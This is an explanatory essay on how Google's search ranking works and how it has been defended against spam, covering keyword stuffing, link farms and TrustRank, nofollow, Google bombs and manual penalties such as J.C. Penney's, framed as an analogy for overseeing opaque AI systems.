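# How search engines have controlled opaque ranking systems against spam, and what this teaches about overseeing AI

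## How a search engine ranks pages and why people game it

A search engine copies pages from the web and files them in an index. When somebody types a query, it picks a handful of those pages and puts them in order. The order matters a lot to site owners because searchers seldom look past the first five or ten results. A shop that climbs from the third page of results to the top of the first can win customers without improving anything it sells. So since the 1990s, site owners have tried to work out what makes a page rank highly and to supply it, and search companies have kept changing their ranking criteria.

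Google runs the most widely used search engine. Its ranking system is too large for any one engineer to fully understand, and most of the details are secret. The record of the company's contest with site owners covers more than two decades and shows how people steer an automated system they only partly understand while others probe it for weaknesses. Companies that build AI systems now have a similar job.

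### One query, from index to results

The fullest public account of how Google ranks pages comes from Pandu Nayak, the vice president leading its search quality team. He testified on October 18, 2023, as Google's own witness in the US government's antitrust case against the company. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023) covers the morning session. In a later call with Google's lawyers and an academic expert, James Allan, Nayak typed "james allan umass" into Google and opened an internal debugging window. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) contains redacted notes of that call, and this section uses the query as an example.

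A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Nayak estimates that the web holds trillions of documents. Google keeps hundreds of billions of them in its index, and only those can appear in results. It leaves out the rest partly to save storage and partly because so much of the web is spam, an amount Nayak called "frankly quite shocking".

The index works like the one at the back of a book, listing the pages on which each word occurs. The system first rewrites and expands the query. "Umass" becomes "University of Massachusetts", and "Allan" might also be "Allen". It then finds the pages listed under every word in the query. Nayak agreed under cross-examination that a simple match can turn up ten million pages (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). No computer can examine that many in the fraction of a second available, so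 Google sorts the lists to put likely good pages near the front and stops once it has tens of thousands. In the past, it sorted them by PageRank, a score that it computes from links.

Core signals then cut the tens of thousands of pages to a few hundred. They measure how well a page fits the topic, how trustworthy it seems, and whether it suits the searcher's location. Another core signal, Navboost, records which results people clicked for the same query over the past 13 months. Most of the machine-learning models, which learn patterns from data, run only after this cut. RankBrain runs on just the top 20 or 30 pages and may adjust their scores, since running it on hundreds would take too much computing power. RankEmbed also runs earlier, when it adds a few pages that word matching misses. The searcher sees about ten web results.

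A page removed by one of these cuts never reaches the later stages, even if they would have scored it highly. This also limits what Google can learn from its users. As Nayak pointed out, people can click only on pages that Google has shown them, so Google gets no click data on a good page that the system wrongly drops at the start.

### Signals, spam and the operator's two levers

A ranking signal is a number that the system computes for a page, or for a page and a query together, to help decide the page's position. The words on the page and where they occur matter most. The text of links from other pages also matters, because it usually describes the page being linked to. Some signals, such as a page's age, affect ranking differently depending on the query. Someone searching for a sports team wants pages from this morning, but a ten-year-old turkey recipe may be better than one published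 today.

Nobody outside Google knows how many signals there are, and the company's own figures vary. Nayak said "several hundred" in the morning and "maybe over a hundred" in the afternoon. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak* reports that Google used to cite more than 200 signals and, briefly in 2010, 10,000, because many signals had over 50 variations each. The later notes distinguish more than 100 "raw" signals from the top-level signals that combine them. Much of the variation probably comes from counting different things.

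Every signal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the operator wants but cannot measure directly. Google wants relevant and reliable pages, but it has to rely on measures such as how often a word occurs on a page or how many sites link to it. Site owners exploit this by raising those counts without making their pages more relevant or reliable.

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing a site, or the links to it, so that it ranks higher. Much of it is harmless, and Google itself advises site owners on marking up pages and making them load faster. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) gives the industry's usual division into "white hat" techniques, which search engines approve of, and "black hat" techniques, which they try to detect and punish. Black hat techniques produce web spam, meaning pages, links or text made to manipulate a search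 engine rather than to serve readers. Google's published spam policies draw roughly the same line, and now also cover attempts to manipulate its AI-written answers. Many of these policies depend on the purpose of a page or link, which a program cannot observe. It has to infer the purpose from the page and the links around it, and will sometimes get an honest site wrong.

Google acts against spam in two main ways. An algorithm update changes the automated ranking or spam-detection systems for all sites at once. A manual action is a penalty that a human reviewer applies to one site, or part of one. An update reaches pages that no reviewer will ever open, but it can also harm thousands of innocent sites. Manual actions are much more precise, but each one takes a reviewer's time.

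### Keyword stuffing and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people or systems optimise for it. Early web search was a very clear example.

Many search engines scored relevance with some form of a formula known as TF-IDF, which Farooq describes. TF, or term frequency, is the share of a page's words that match the search term. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is larger for words that few pages contain, so that "camera" counts for more than "the". The score multiplies the two:

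$$\text{score} = \text{TF} \times \text{IDF}$$

Suppose an honest 300-word page about cameras uses the word "camera" six times, giving it a term frequency of 0.02. A rival page of the same length repeats the word 90 times and gets 0.3. The IDF factor is the same for both pages because it depends on the whole collection, and no single spammer can change it. The stuffed page therefore scores fifteen times as high, even though it is worse to read.

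Ranking pages by how often they used a word was sensible when people wrote only for readers, because a page that kept mentioning cameras was probably about cameras. Once authors began repeating words to rank higher, a high count was mostly a sign that the author wanted to rank for that word. Repetition was easy, and an author could hide it from readers by using white text on a white background.

Spammers also filled the "meta" tags, a part of a page's code where authors could list its subjects for search engines. Farooq reports that search engines now usually ignore those tags because of the spam. Ignoring them keeps the spam from affecting rankings, but it also discards the information that honest authors put there.

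Engineers can also keep a signal and make it harder to inflate. The January 2025 notes describe Google's traditional approach as being in the style of Okapi BM25, a relevance formula in which repetition brings diminishing returns. With a common setting, and for a page of average length, a word that occurs $f$ times contributes

$$\frac{2.2\,f}{f + 1.2}$$

times its rarity weight. One occurrence gives 1, ten give about 1.96, and a hundred give about 2.17. No amount of repetition gets past 2.2. BM25 was not an anti-spam device in origin, but it takes away most of the reward for stuffing. Spammers could still spread their words across titles, web addresses and the text of links on other sites. Keyword stuffing remains on Google's list of forbidden practices in 2026.

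### Two kinds of opacity

People often call Google's ranking a black box, and they can mean two rather different things by it.

Outsiders cannot inspect Google's ranking system because Google publishes its aims and rules but not its formulas. It keeps the formulas secret partly for commercial reasons and partly because a spammer who knew the exact weight of each signal would know where to spend money. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, Google argued on appeal that handing over certain index data, including spam scores, would let spammers reverse-engineer some of its algorithms. Withholding that data would also protect Google from competitors.

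The other is that insiders, who can read the code, still cannot predict everything it will do. Engineers chose the formula for most of the signals, but more than a hundred signals interact across hundreds of billions of changing pages and on queries that nobody has typed before. Google therefore tests proposed changes. One column of a chart shown in court represented 616,386 experiments in which engineers ran a proposed change against a stock of sample queries. Nayak explained that the number was so large because such tests are quick and need little approval, but engineers would also need fewer tests if they could work out the effects without running them. The learned models add to the difficulty because even the people who built them cannot fully tell how they arrive at a score.

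A leak or a court order can end the secrecy around Google's code, but even publishing every line would not make it possible to predict how the search engine will behave on tomorrow's queries.

### What it takes to control the results

If nobody can predict how the whole system will behave, the operator needs some way to manage what it does, here called behavioural control. This consists of noticing bad results, tracing their cause, correcting them without breaking other results, and keeping them corrected as the web changes.

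Bad results are hard to detect automatically because they can score as highly as good ones. Google pays people to judge samples of results, and it also hears from outsiders. In one case described in the January 2025 notes, the query "did the Holocaust occur" reportedly returned a Holocaust denier as the top link. Google then changed its ranking so that reliable results came first, but the public version of the notes does not include the technical fix.

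For tracing, engineers have the debugging window that Nayak opened on the call. It lists the ten results with each page's score on every top-level signal and a total, "Final IR" (for information retrieval). An engineer can pick two results and compare them signal by signal. According to the notes, a top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals:

$$S = w_1 \log x_1 + w_2 \log x_2 + \dots$$

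Because the score is a sum, it is possible to see which term put one page above another. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in a raw signal adds the same fixed amount, so a spammer who has already inflated a signal has to work ten times as hard for the next step up. Google also designs its signals to be monotonic, so more of a signal always pushes a page's rank in the same direction. This helps engineers reason about the system, but it presumably also helps spammers, who can guess which way to push a signal without knowing its weight.

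To check a correction, an engineer runs it on a set of perhaps 15,000 queries whose results human raters have already judged. Most changes alter only a few results, Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, so raters have to judge only the new ones. Engineers can therefore find out with little extra rating whether fixing one query has worsened the results for others, provided the sample includes queries like the ones affected.

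No correction is permanent. Google retires signals when better ones come along, and also when changes to the internet make them ineffective. Some, though not all, of those changes come from spammers adapting to the last correction.

### Cheating from outside and bad targets inside

The January 2025 notes give two separate reasons why Google avoids simply predicting which results people will click. Clicks are easy to manipulate, and they are a poor proxy for what helps users.

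In the first case, an outsider games the system. The signal might work fairly well if everyone behaved, as word counts did before keyword stuffing. In the second case, Google tunes the system to an imperfect measure, and the system would go wrong even if every site owner were honest. For instance, an early Google signal compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google had shown it, so it favoured whatever was already at the top of the page.

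Spam and a poorly chosen ranking formula need different remedies. Keeping the formula secret slows spammers down, but it doesn't fix a formula that ranks pages by the wrong thing. A better measure of what users want helps fix the formula, but it may also give spammers something new to game.

### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly all of this evidence is about Google, and most of it comes from Google. The government's lawyer objected when questions to Nayak seemed to stray to other search engines, and the judge took the testimony to be about Google alone. Microsoft's Bing is just as proprietary, and much less information about it is public.

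Nayak's testimony also supported Google's legal case. The Hindu reported that Google was using such testimony to argue that the quality of its search, rather than its payments for default placement on devices, helped explain its popularity. In 2023, Google benefited from presenting its vast store of click data as one useful input among many. By early 2025 the question was what data Google might have to share with competitors, and the emphasis had shifted. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), again with Google's lawyers on the line, Kim repeatedly stresses how easily a rival with Google's click and query data could copy its work. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but each helped Google's case at the time.

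The evidence also has gaps. The notes of both calls are summaries, with names, formulas and examples blacked out. Judge Amit Mehta allowed high-level descriptions of the technology into the public record but withheld details such as data inputs and the number of training examples. The public can learn what many of the parts are, but not how much each one counts. When Mehta asked whether Navboost was in the top 10 percent of signals, the top quarter or the top half, Nayak would say only that it was important. Internal slides from before the trial and the points Nayak conceded under cross-examination deserve somewhat more trust than the rest, because Google had less to gain from them.

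## Link farms and the repair of PageRank

Keyword stuffing worked because search engines counted words, and a page's author controls every word on it. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, then at Stanford University, described a prototype search engine called Google that also counted the links other people made to a page, which seemed to be outside the author's control. Within a few years, site owners were manufacturing links by the thousand. Researchers then found a way to make most of these links worthless, so spammers needed links from pages that search engines trusted.

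### Why links looked hard to fake

Brin and Page (1998), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, already treated manipulation as a serious problem and knew of many companies that specialised in it. Matching words gave poor results even when nobody was cheating. One major search engine returned a page with a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks" for the query "Bill Clinton".

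Links seemed more trustworthy than a page's own text because somebody else had to make them. An author could repeat a word 90 times in a minute but could not put a link on Yahoo's home page, and Brin and Page reasoned that Yahoo would probably not link to a bad page. Scores based on the links of the whole web also looked stable, since a few changes in one part of the web hardly affect them.

PageRank turns this idea into a number. The score of a page $p$ is

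$$r(p) = \frac{1-c}{N} + c \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r(q)}{\text{out}(q)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pages on the web, the sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$, and $\text{out}(q)$ is the number of links on page $q$. The damping factor $c$ is usually 0.85. (The 1998 paper leaves out the $N$, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order.) Each page passes on 85% of its score in equal shares to the pages it links to, so the most valuable link comes from a page with a high score and few other links. Because every score depends on other scores, a computer starts with a guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores barely change. Brin and Page could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours on an ordinary workstation.

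They also described the score as the behaviour of a "random surfer", who keeps clicking links at random but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. With $c$ at 0.85, the surfer jumps 15% of the time, and a page's PageRank is the chance of finding the surfer there. The jump can land on any page, so even a worthless page that nobody links to has a score of at least $(1-c)/N$. Spammers built link farms to exploit this minimum score.

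### What a thousand worthless pages can do

Suppose a spammer sets up $k$ farm pages, each with a single link to a target page. The target links back to all of them and to nothing else, and nobody outside links to any of these pages. If the target scores $t$ and each farm page scores $b$, the formula gives

$$t = \frac{1-c}{N} + ckb, \qquad b = \frac{1-c}{N} + \frac{ct}{k}$$

Putting the second equation into the first and solving for $t$ gives

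$$t = \frac{1+ck}{N(1+c)}$$

With $c = 0.85$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the target's score is $(851/1.85)/N$, or about $460/N$. An average page scores about $1/N$, so the target scores about 460 times the average although no independent person has linked to it. Each farm page scores only about half the average, so none of them looks important.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. They also showed why spammers might cooperate. Suppose two spammers each own a farm of 1,000 pages, and they edit only their two target pages, so that each links only to the other instead of to its own farm. By the paper's formula, both targets rise from 460 to 851 times the average. The farms' combined score stays the same, but less of it flows back to farm pages that no searcher will ever visit.

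Even a score of 460 times the average was well below the scores of the top sites. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004), an earlier paper by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina with Pedersen of Yahoo, used an index of 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. Its figures imply that the top 86 sites averaged about 18,000 times the mean score, and the next 665 about 2,300 times. A farm would need roughly 5,000 members to match that second group, but members were easy to create. The paper describes pages that linked to thousands of host names, composed of camera model names, that all led to the same machine.

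Links from outside help the target too. If outside pages pass a total score of $L$ to it, the target gains

$$\frac{L}{1-c^2}$$

or about 3.6 times $L$. The target passes the extra score to its farm pages and they pass it back. Each round trip returns $c^2$, or 72%, of what went out, and the series $1 + c^2 + c^4 + \dots$ adds up to 3.6.

One good outside link can contribute as much score as the whole farm. A page with 1,500 times the average score and ten links passes $127.5/N$ through each link. The 1,000 farm pages together also contribute $127.5/N$, before any score circulates through the loop.

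### TrustRank and the choice of a starting point

In their 1998 paper, Brin and Page mentioned a variation of PageRank in which the random jump leads only to one page or a chosen group of pages. They thought this could make the system "nearly impossible" to mislead deliberately. Gyöngyi and colleagues developed the idea into a working procedure, TrustRank. It relies on the assumption that good pages seldom link to bad ones, since their authors have little reason to.

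A person first checks a small set of "seed" pages. The calculation then runs as before, except that the random jump leads only to approved seeds. With $S$ approved seeds, each receives $(1-c)/S$ from the jump at every step, and all other pages receive trust only through links. Trust shrinks by the factor $c$ at each link and is split among all the links on a page, so it fades with distance from the seeds.

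For the link farm this removes the $(1-c)/N$ from both equations:

$$t = ckb + L, \qquad b = \frac{ct}{k}$$

Substituting gives $t = c^2 t + L$, and so

$$t = \frac{L}{1-c^2}$$

Adding farm pages beyond the first no longer raises the target's score, and if no trusted score arrives from outside the farm, the target scores zero. A spammer who obtains some trusted score can still multiply it by 3.6 with a single page that links back, but renting more host names won't help the spammer obtain it.

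To find seeds from which trust would spread widely, Gyöngyi and colleagues ran PageRank on the AltaVista sites with every link reversed, which gives high scores to sites that link to many others. The top 25,000 were full of spam, because spammers had copied an entire public web directory, links included, to make their own sites look useful. The researchers removed every site that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. They inspected the top 1,250 of these by hand and approved only 178. Each one had to be free of spam and run by an identifiable institution or company, which made it less likely to turn to spam later.

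### How well it worked

To test the method, the researchers sorted the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 buckets, each with 5% of the total score. The first bucket held 86 sites and the last held 5 million. The researchers drew 50 sites at random from each bucket, because a plain random sample would have consisted mostly of tiny sites that searchers never see. Of the 1,000 sites drawn, 748 were usable, of which 613 were good and 135 were spam.

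Almost 20% of the sites in the second PageRank bucket were spam, and in the ninth and tenth buckets the share reached half. The researchers then sorted the sites by TrustRank into buckets of the same sizes. The top five TrustRank buckets held almost no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank bucket fell seven buckets on average, while good sites mostly stayed in place.

TrustRank performed much less well further down the ranking. In its top ten buckets together, 86% of sites were good, against 82% in the whole sample, and these buckets contained only 55% of the good sites. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links and scored zero whatever their quality. Gyöngyi and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because such sites rank low anyway. That is reasonable for a search engine, but less reassuring for the owner of a new, honest site that no trusted site links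 to yet.

The test had other weak points. Gyöngyi did all the judging, which took weeks, because the team could not find a search-company expert with the time. The team also discarded 43 sites, most of them East Asian, that it could not evaluate without an English translation. And the data dated from August 2003, before spammers had any reason to adapt to TrustRank. Even so, TrustRank needed remarkably little human effort for its scale. People inspected 1,250 candidate sites, and the algorithm used links to score 31 million.

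A small example in the paper also shows a gap in the design. On an imaginary web of seven pages, a person checks three and finds that two are good and one is spam. The spam page still gets a trust score of 0.13, slightly above the 0.12 of one of the good pages, because an approved page links to it. The calculation uses the reviewer's judgement only to decide where trust starts and ignores the finding that a page is bad.

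Google seems to have ended up with an idea similar to TrustRank. In 1998 PageRank was one of the two distinguishing features of Google's prototype. In the U.S. Department of Justice notes of the February 2025 call, HJ Kim describes it as a single signal relating to "distance from a known good source", and as one input to a quality score. This description fits TrustRank much better than the 1998 formula, which doesn't use known good sources. Kim does not explain who picks the sources, how Google measures the distance or when it made the change, so the notes do not establish that Google adopted TrustRank itself.

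### Looking for the farms themselves

TrustRank lowers a link farm's score without identifying the farm. Other researchers tried to find the farms, partly so that human reviewers would know where to look.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina developed one method from the farm calculation. They compute a site's ordinary PageRank, $r$, and then a second score, $r'$, in which the random jump leads only to known good sites. The fraction

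$$\frac{r - r'}{r}$$

is the site's relative "spam mass". It is close to 1 for a target that owes its rank to a farm and close to 0 for a site with plenty of links from good sites. On the AltaVista index the method flagged 25,000 sites, and about 95% of them really were targets of very large farms. That is a low error rate, but it still leaves something like 1,250 sites that a search engine would have accused wrongly if it had acted without checking.

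Other detectors look for unusual patterns of links. Programs that generate farms tend to give thousands of pages exactly the same number of links, far more pages than would normally share that number. This test misses spammers who vary the number. Another test looks for groups of pages that multiply the score they receive by an unusually large factor, as allied farms do, but it also flags bloggers who often link to one another.

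*A Survey on Web Spam Detection Methods* (Ghiam and Nemaney Pour, 2012) describes a method that marks a page as a likely farm member if it exchanges links with at least three other pages. The method then adds any page that links to several marked ones. It was precise but missed farms made of duplicate pages. A later version compared links between domains and caught more spam, but risked flagging innocent sites.

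A more fundamental difficulty than bad tuning is that a group of pages can promote a target whatever the group's structure, as Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli (2005) found in *Inside PageRank*. A spammer can therefore accept a slightly lower score for an arrangement that looks natural. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina expected this, and analysed an irregularly linked group of pages that turned out to be seven allied farms. TrustRank has an advantage here because it removes the score that the farm pages would have contributed, however the spammer arranges them, without needing to recognise the farm.

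### Getting links from trusted pages

A big farm was no longer much use against a TrustRank-like system, so spammers had to raise $L$, the score from outside. They already knew several ways to do this, two of which Gyöngyi and colleagues had named in 2004. A spammer could post links on an unmoderated message board, or publish a "honey pot", some useful pages with hidden links to spam, and wait for honest authors to link to it.

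Farooq lists several more. Spammers added their sites to web directories that accepted entries from users. They bought expired domain names because links to the previous owner's site still pointed there. Some sent websites fake visits that appeared to come from the spammer's site. Many websites published their visitor logs, which then contained links to the spammer. Spammers could also hack a respectable site and insert links, or pay its owner for one.

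All of these break the assumption that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Ghiam and Nemaney Pour report that a follow-up study found many spam pages with plenty of links from good pages, for which TrustRank gave the wrong answer. In that study, checking how fast pages gained links caught only a few more, since some spam pages hardly change their links. Ghiam and Nemaney Pour consider a link from a good page harder to defend against than a link farm.

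Blog comments were an especially easy source of links for spammers. Anyone could use a program to post thousands of them, and the links in them came from a real person's site. A search engine could not easily distinguish the blogger's links from those strangers had added, but the blog's own software could, because it had handled the comments.

Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) asked the makers of blogging software to label the links that visitors posted. From January 2005, a program could add the attribute `rel="nofollow"` to the code of any such link. Readers would notice no difference, but Google would give the link no credit in its rankings. Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines backed the plan, as did the companies behind WordPress, LiveJournal, Blogger and other services. Most bloggers would get the change automatically with a software update.

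The nofollow attribute stops a link from helping the linked page's ranking, but it does not demote any site. Google stressed that the attribute did not count against the site hosting the comment. It did not count against the linked site either. If it had, anyone could have damaged a competitor by posting comments full of links to the competitor's site. However, nofollow also removed the ranking value of honest commenters' links to relevant pages.

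Spammers carried on, as the writer Mark Pilgrim had predicted. A day before the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *rel=“nofollow”* (2005) that Pilgrim expected them to keep going in the hope of hitting an undefended site, though Willison himself was more optimistic. A spam program can post another thousand comments for almost nothing, so it hardly matters to its owner if most of them are useless.

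In 2019 Google closed the comments on its blog for site owners, where its staff had found most of them off-topic or "outright spammy". The nofollow attribute had failed to prevent comment spam, as Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* concluded, but it still protected Google's rankings, because links marked with it earn no credit, however many a spammer posts. It was useful enough for this purpose that Google extended it from comments to paid links, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Thoughts On Link Building Through Comment Spamming* (2011) notes.

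### Google bombs

The words in a link also count towards the page it leads to. Brin and Page demonstrated this in 1998 with the query "bill clinton". Their prototype returned the White House website as the top result without ever having downloaded it, relying instead on the words other people had used in links to the site.

Pranksters soon exploited this. Farooq traces the term "Google bomb" to a 2001 blog post in which Adam Mathes urged readers to link to a friend's site with the words "talentless hack". The best-known bomb attached the phrase "miserable failure" to President George W. Bush. The words appeared nowhere on Bush's site, as *Click Here for Googlebombs* (2007) points out, but enough people had used them in links to the site for it to rank for the phrase. Rare phrases were easy to target because hardly any other pages competed for them.

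Google left Googlebombs alone for years. It explained that they had low priority because they concerned phrases "well off the beaten path" (Bryant, 2007, *Googlebombs Away*). However, *Google kills the political Googlebomb* (2007) reports that many people took a bomb on "weapons of mass destruction" for a joke by Google itself rather than the work of outsiders.

Google changed its analysis of links rather than removing Bush's page from the results for "miserable failure" by hand. Removing the page would have left every other bomb in place and given people a better reason to believe that Google was editing its results for political effect. Moulton and Carattini (2007) announced in *A quick word about Googlebombs* that searches for the bombed phrases would now typically return articles and discussion about the bombs.

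The project was small. Moulton and Carattini estimated that there were fewer than a hundred well-known bombs, and Matt Cutts, in *Algorithm to reduce Googlebomb impact*, thanked the pair for spending some of their "20% time" on it, the part of the week that Google let staff use for side projects. The fix also worked across languages without a list of phrases for each. A news story from the time, *google fixes 'some' link bombs*, reports that Portuguese searches for "drunken despot" no longer led to pages about Brazil's president, and Russian searches for "enemy of the people" no longer led to Vladimir Putin's biography.

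Google did not publish the method. It ran the detection program only from time to time, and a run in December 2008 failed to flag the query "failure". In *Detecting Googlebombs*, Cutts attributed such misses to changes in the web's links and in how Google collects pages. He also cited the history of that query as evidence that Google runs its algorithms and then sticks with the output. This principle was fairly easy to keep when the error was a joke about a politician, but it would be harder to keep if a mistake sent customers to the wrong shop.

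## Penalties applied by hand: J.C. Penney and manual actions

Google already made exceptions to its principle of sticking with its algorithms' output. Its reviewers could penalise a single site by hand, and in February 2011 they penalised J.C. Penney, one of the largest US department store chains. For months, including the Christmas shopping season, Penney had been the first result for searches as broad as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". It ranked above Samsonite's own site for "Samsonite carry on luggage". *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (2011), David Segal's investigation for The New York Times, explained how Penney had managed this.

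### Two thousand links to a page of dresses

The Times asked Doug Pierce, a search specialist in New York, to examine the links to Penney's site. Pierce found 2,015 pages on which phrases such as "casual dresses" or "little black dress" linked to Penney's main page for dresses. Most of the pages had nothing to do with clothes. One was on a site about nuclear engineering and another on one about casinos. Segal concluded that somebody had paid for thousands of such links. Penney said it had not authorised or known about them, and fired its search consultants.

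Software had trouble catching links like these because they came from hundreds of unrelated sites rather than from a link farm with a recognizable pattern, and a payment leaves no trace in a page's code. But nobody at Google had gone back to check whether earlier violations by Penney's site had stopped, either. Matt Cutts, who led the company's webspam team, told Segal that Google had caught the site breaking its rules three times before, most recently in November 2010.

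Google began its manual action on the evening of Wednesday, February 9. At seven o'clock Penney was still first for "Samsonite carry on luggage", and by nine it was 71st. Across 59 search terms that the Times followed, Penney's average position was 1.3 on February 1, 4 on February 8 and 52 on February 10. The small drop before the manual action fits Cutts's statement that a change to the algorithm had started to work against the links. The much larger drop came when people stepped in. (Google later automated more of this work with an update called Penguin.)

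Google had been harsher with BMW in 2006, when it removed the carmaker's German site from its index. DW's *Google Removes BMW's German Web Site From Search Index* (2006) reports that the site contained repeated phrases such as "new cars" and "used cars" that visitors never saw. Search engines that fetched these pages received the text, while a script in visitors' browsers immediately redirected them to another page. Showing search engines one thing and people another is called cloaking. It is easier to prove than a payment, because a reviewer can load both versions of the page and compare them.

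Cutts published pictures of both versions in *Ramping up on international webspam*. BMW had already taken down some of the pages, but Cutts expected Google to ask who had made them and to want assurances that they wouldn't come back. BMW's site returned to the index within days. In the same post, Cutts told another, unnamed carmaker that its 30-day removal for hidden text would end two days early because the text was gone.

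### From detection to reconsideration

A manual action starts when Google's analysts find spam that the automated systems missed, or when somebody reports it. Google has changed how it uses reports from the public. In July 2020, according to Search Engine Roundtable, Google said it used them only to improve its detection software. In April 2026 it revised its page *Report spam, phishing, or malware* to say that a report may lead to a manual action. Search Engine Land noted that Google would also send the reporter's words verbatim to the site's owner. People objected, and about a week later Google said it would not process reports containing personal information, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New* (2026).

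A human reviewer then decides whether the site breaks the spam policies and how much of it to penalise. Under the current rules in Google's *Manual actions report*, an action can cover one section, such as every address under "/real-estate/", or the entire site. When strangers have filled a good site's forum with spam, Google usually penalises only the affected pages. If a large share of the sites on a free web host are spam, it may penalise the whole host, including the sites of honest customers. Penalised pages rank lower or disappear from the results, and searchers see no sign of the penalty.

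The owner gets a notice through Search Console, Google's free service for people who run websites. The notice gives the type of violation and the pattern of pages affected, but may not list every page. Owners who have never registered for the service don't receive the notice. Google's *This year in Search Spam* (2019) reports that the company generated 186 million messages of all kinds in 2018 and delivered 96 million. Google keeps the rest in case the owners register later.

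To get the penalty lifted, the owner has to fix every affected page. Fixing only some of them does not lift it for those pages. An owner with bad incoming links must try to have them removed, and can then submit a list of the remaining ones for Google to ignore. Google may reject a request from an owner who lists every link without trying to remove any.

The owner then sends a reconsideration request explaining what was wrong, what they changed and what the results were. Google usually takes days or weeks to answer, and longer for requests about links. If the reviewer is satisfied, Google revokes the action. Google's *Repeated violations of Webmaster Guidelines* (2015) warned that owners who then return to the old practice will find it harder to succeed with their next request.

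A manual action comes with a notice of the alleged violation and a way to reply, but the owner of a site that loses rank in an algorithm update gets much less. Search Engine Land's *Google Charts “Manual Actions” Against Spam In Search For First Time* points out that Google sent no notices for its large automated updates of 2011 and 2012. Owners could only change their sites and hope that the software detected the changes.

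### What Google has counted

The charts that Search Engine Land described appeared in 2013 and went back to August 2004. Manual actions peaked at 553,994 in one month, apparently June 2011. By 2013 the largest category was "pure spam", Google's term for sites that break its rules repeatedly or egregiously, and the second largest was hacked sites. Penalties for unnatural links, like Penney's, were a small share of the total.

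A second chart showed weekly reconsideration requests, which peaked in the last week of October 2010, just after Google began telling more owners about their penalties. Presumably many of these owners had not known there was anything to appeal. Google did not publish the share of requests that succeeded.

Later totals come from Google's yearly spam reports. Google's *How we fought webspam in 2015* (2016) counted messages about manual actions. It also reported that 33% more sites had cleaned up "towards a successful reconsideration process", but didn't give the number of sites or of successful appeals. The 2016 figure, as reported by Search Engine Land, covers messages about web spam in general and may not be comparable. Google's *How we fought webspam* (2018) again counted manual actions, as did the reports for the next two years, including Google (2020). The 2020 figure comes from Search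 Engine Roundtable's *Google Sent 2.9 Million Manual Webspam Actions In 2020* (2021).

| Year | Messages to site owners | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | more than 4.3 million | manual actions |
| 2016 | more than 9 million | web spam in general |
| 2017 | more than 6 million | manual actions |
| 2018 | about 4 million | manual actions |
| 2019 | about 4.3 million | manual actions |
| 2020 | 2.9 million | manual actions |

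The report for 2021, Google (2022), gives no figures for manual actions, appeals or user reports. It leads with SpamBrain, an automated system that Google says found nearly six times as many spam sites as the year before. The total for 2020 seems to be the last that Google has published. In 2026 SALT.agency's *History is repeating itself* described a significant rise in both manual and automated penalties, mainly because of mass-produced AI text. SALT.agency sells help with such penalties and gives no numbers, and its impression is hard to check without Google's totals.

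It is also unclear how manual some of these actions were. The 2015 total of 4.3 million messages works out at about 490 an hour, day and night. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Webspam Report* (2016) quotes a sceptic who saw "nothing manual about that", and suggests many were partly automated notices about hacked sites. At five minutes each, 4.3 million decisions would keep about 180 people busy full time. Google could afford that, but five minutes is not long to judge a business. Google's report for 2017 mentions "scalable manual actions" against links, which suggests one human decision sometimes covered many sites.

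### What reviewers do that software can't

According to Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important*, software recognises most spam and keeps it from ranking well. Google still employs reviewers to look for what the software misses, and they can demote or remove especially harmful pages, such as those on a hacked site that infects visitors' computers.

Reviewers also study how each piece of spam got past the automated systems, so that engineers can improve detection. One reviewer's work on one site can then affect thousands of others. This is probably the best argument for reviewing by hand, since reviewers could never keep up with spammers one site at a time. Google attributed the lower total for 2020 to algorithms that had already dealt with many of the problems. Such a drop would be expected if reviewers' findings were improving the software, but a smaller review team would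 also produce one.

New rules also tend to need people to enforce them at first. In April 2026 Google banned "back button hijacking", in which a site stops visitors from using the browser's back button to leave. Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026) gave site owners two months to comply before manual actions or automated demotions could begin. This notice is fair to owners who didn't know that an advertising script was hijacking the button, but it also lets spammers keep operating for two more months.

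### Who gets caught

Reviewers reach very little of the web's spam. Google said it found more than 25 billion spammy pages a day in 2019. That year it sent about one manual action message for every two million spammy pages it found. The ratio exaggerates the gap somewhat, because one action can cover a site with thousands of pages and Google may count the same page on many days. beSpacific's *How we fought Search spam on Google in 2020* records that the daily figure rose to 40 billion in 2020. The number of messages fell by a third. An automated update can cover the whole index in less than a day. PPC Land's *Google reverses spam report policy* reports that the March 2026 spam update took about 19.5 hours in all languages worldwide.

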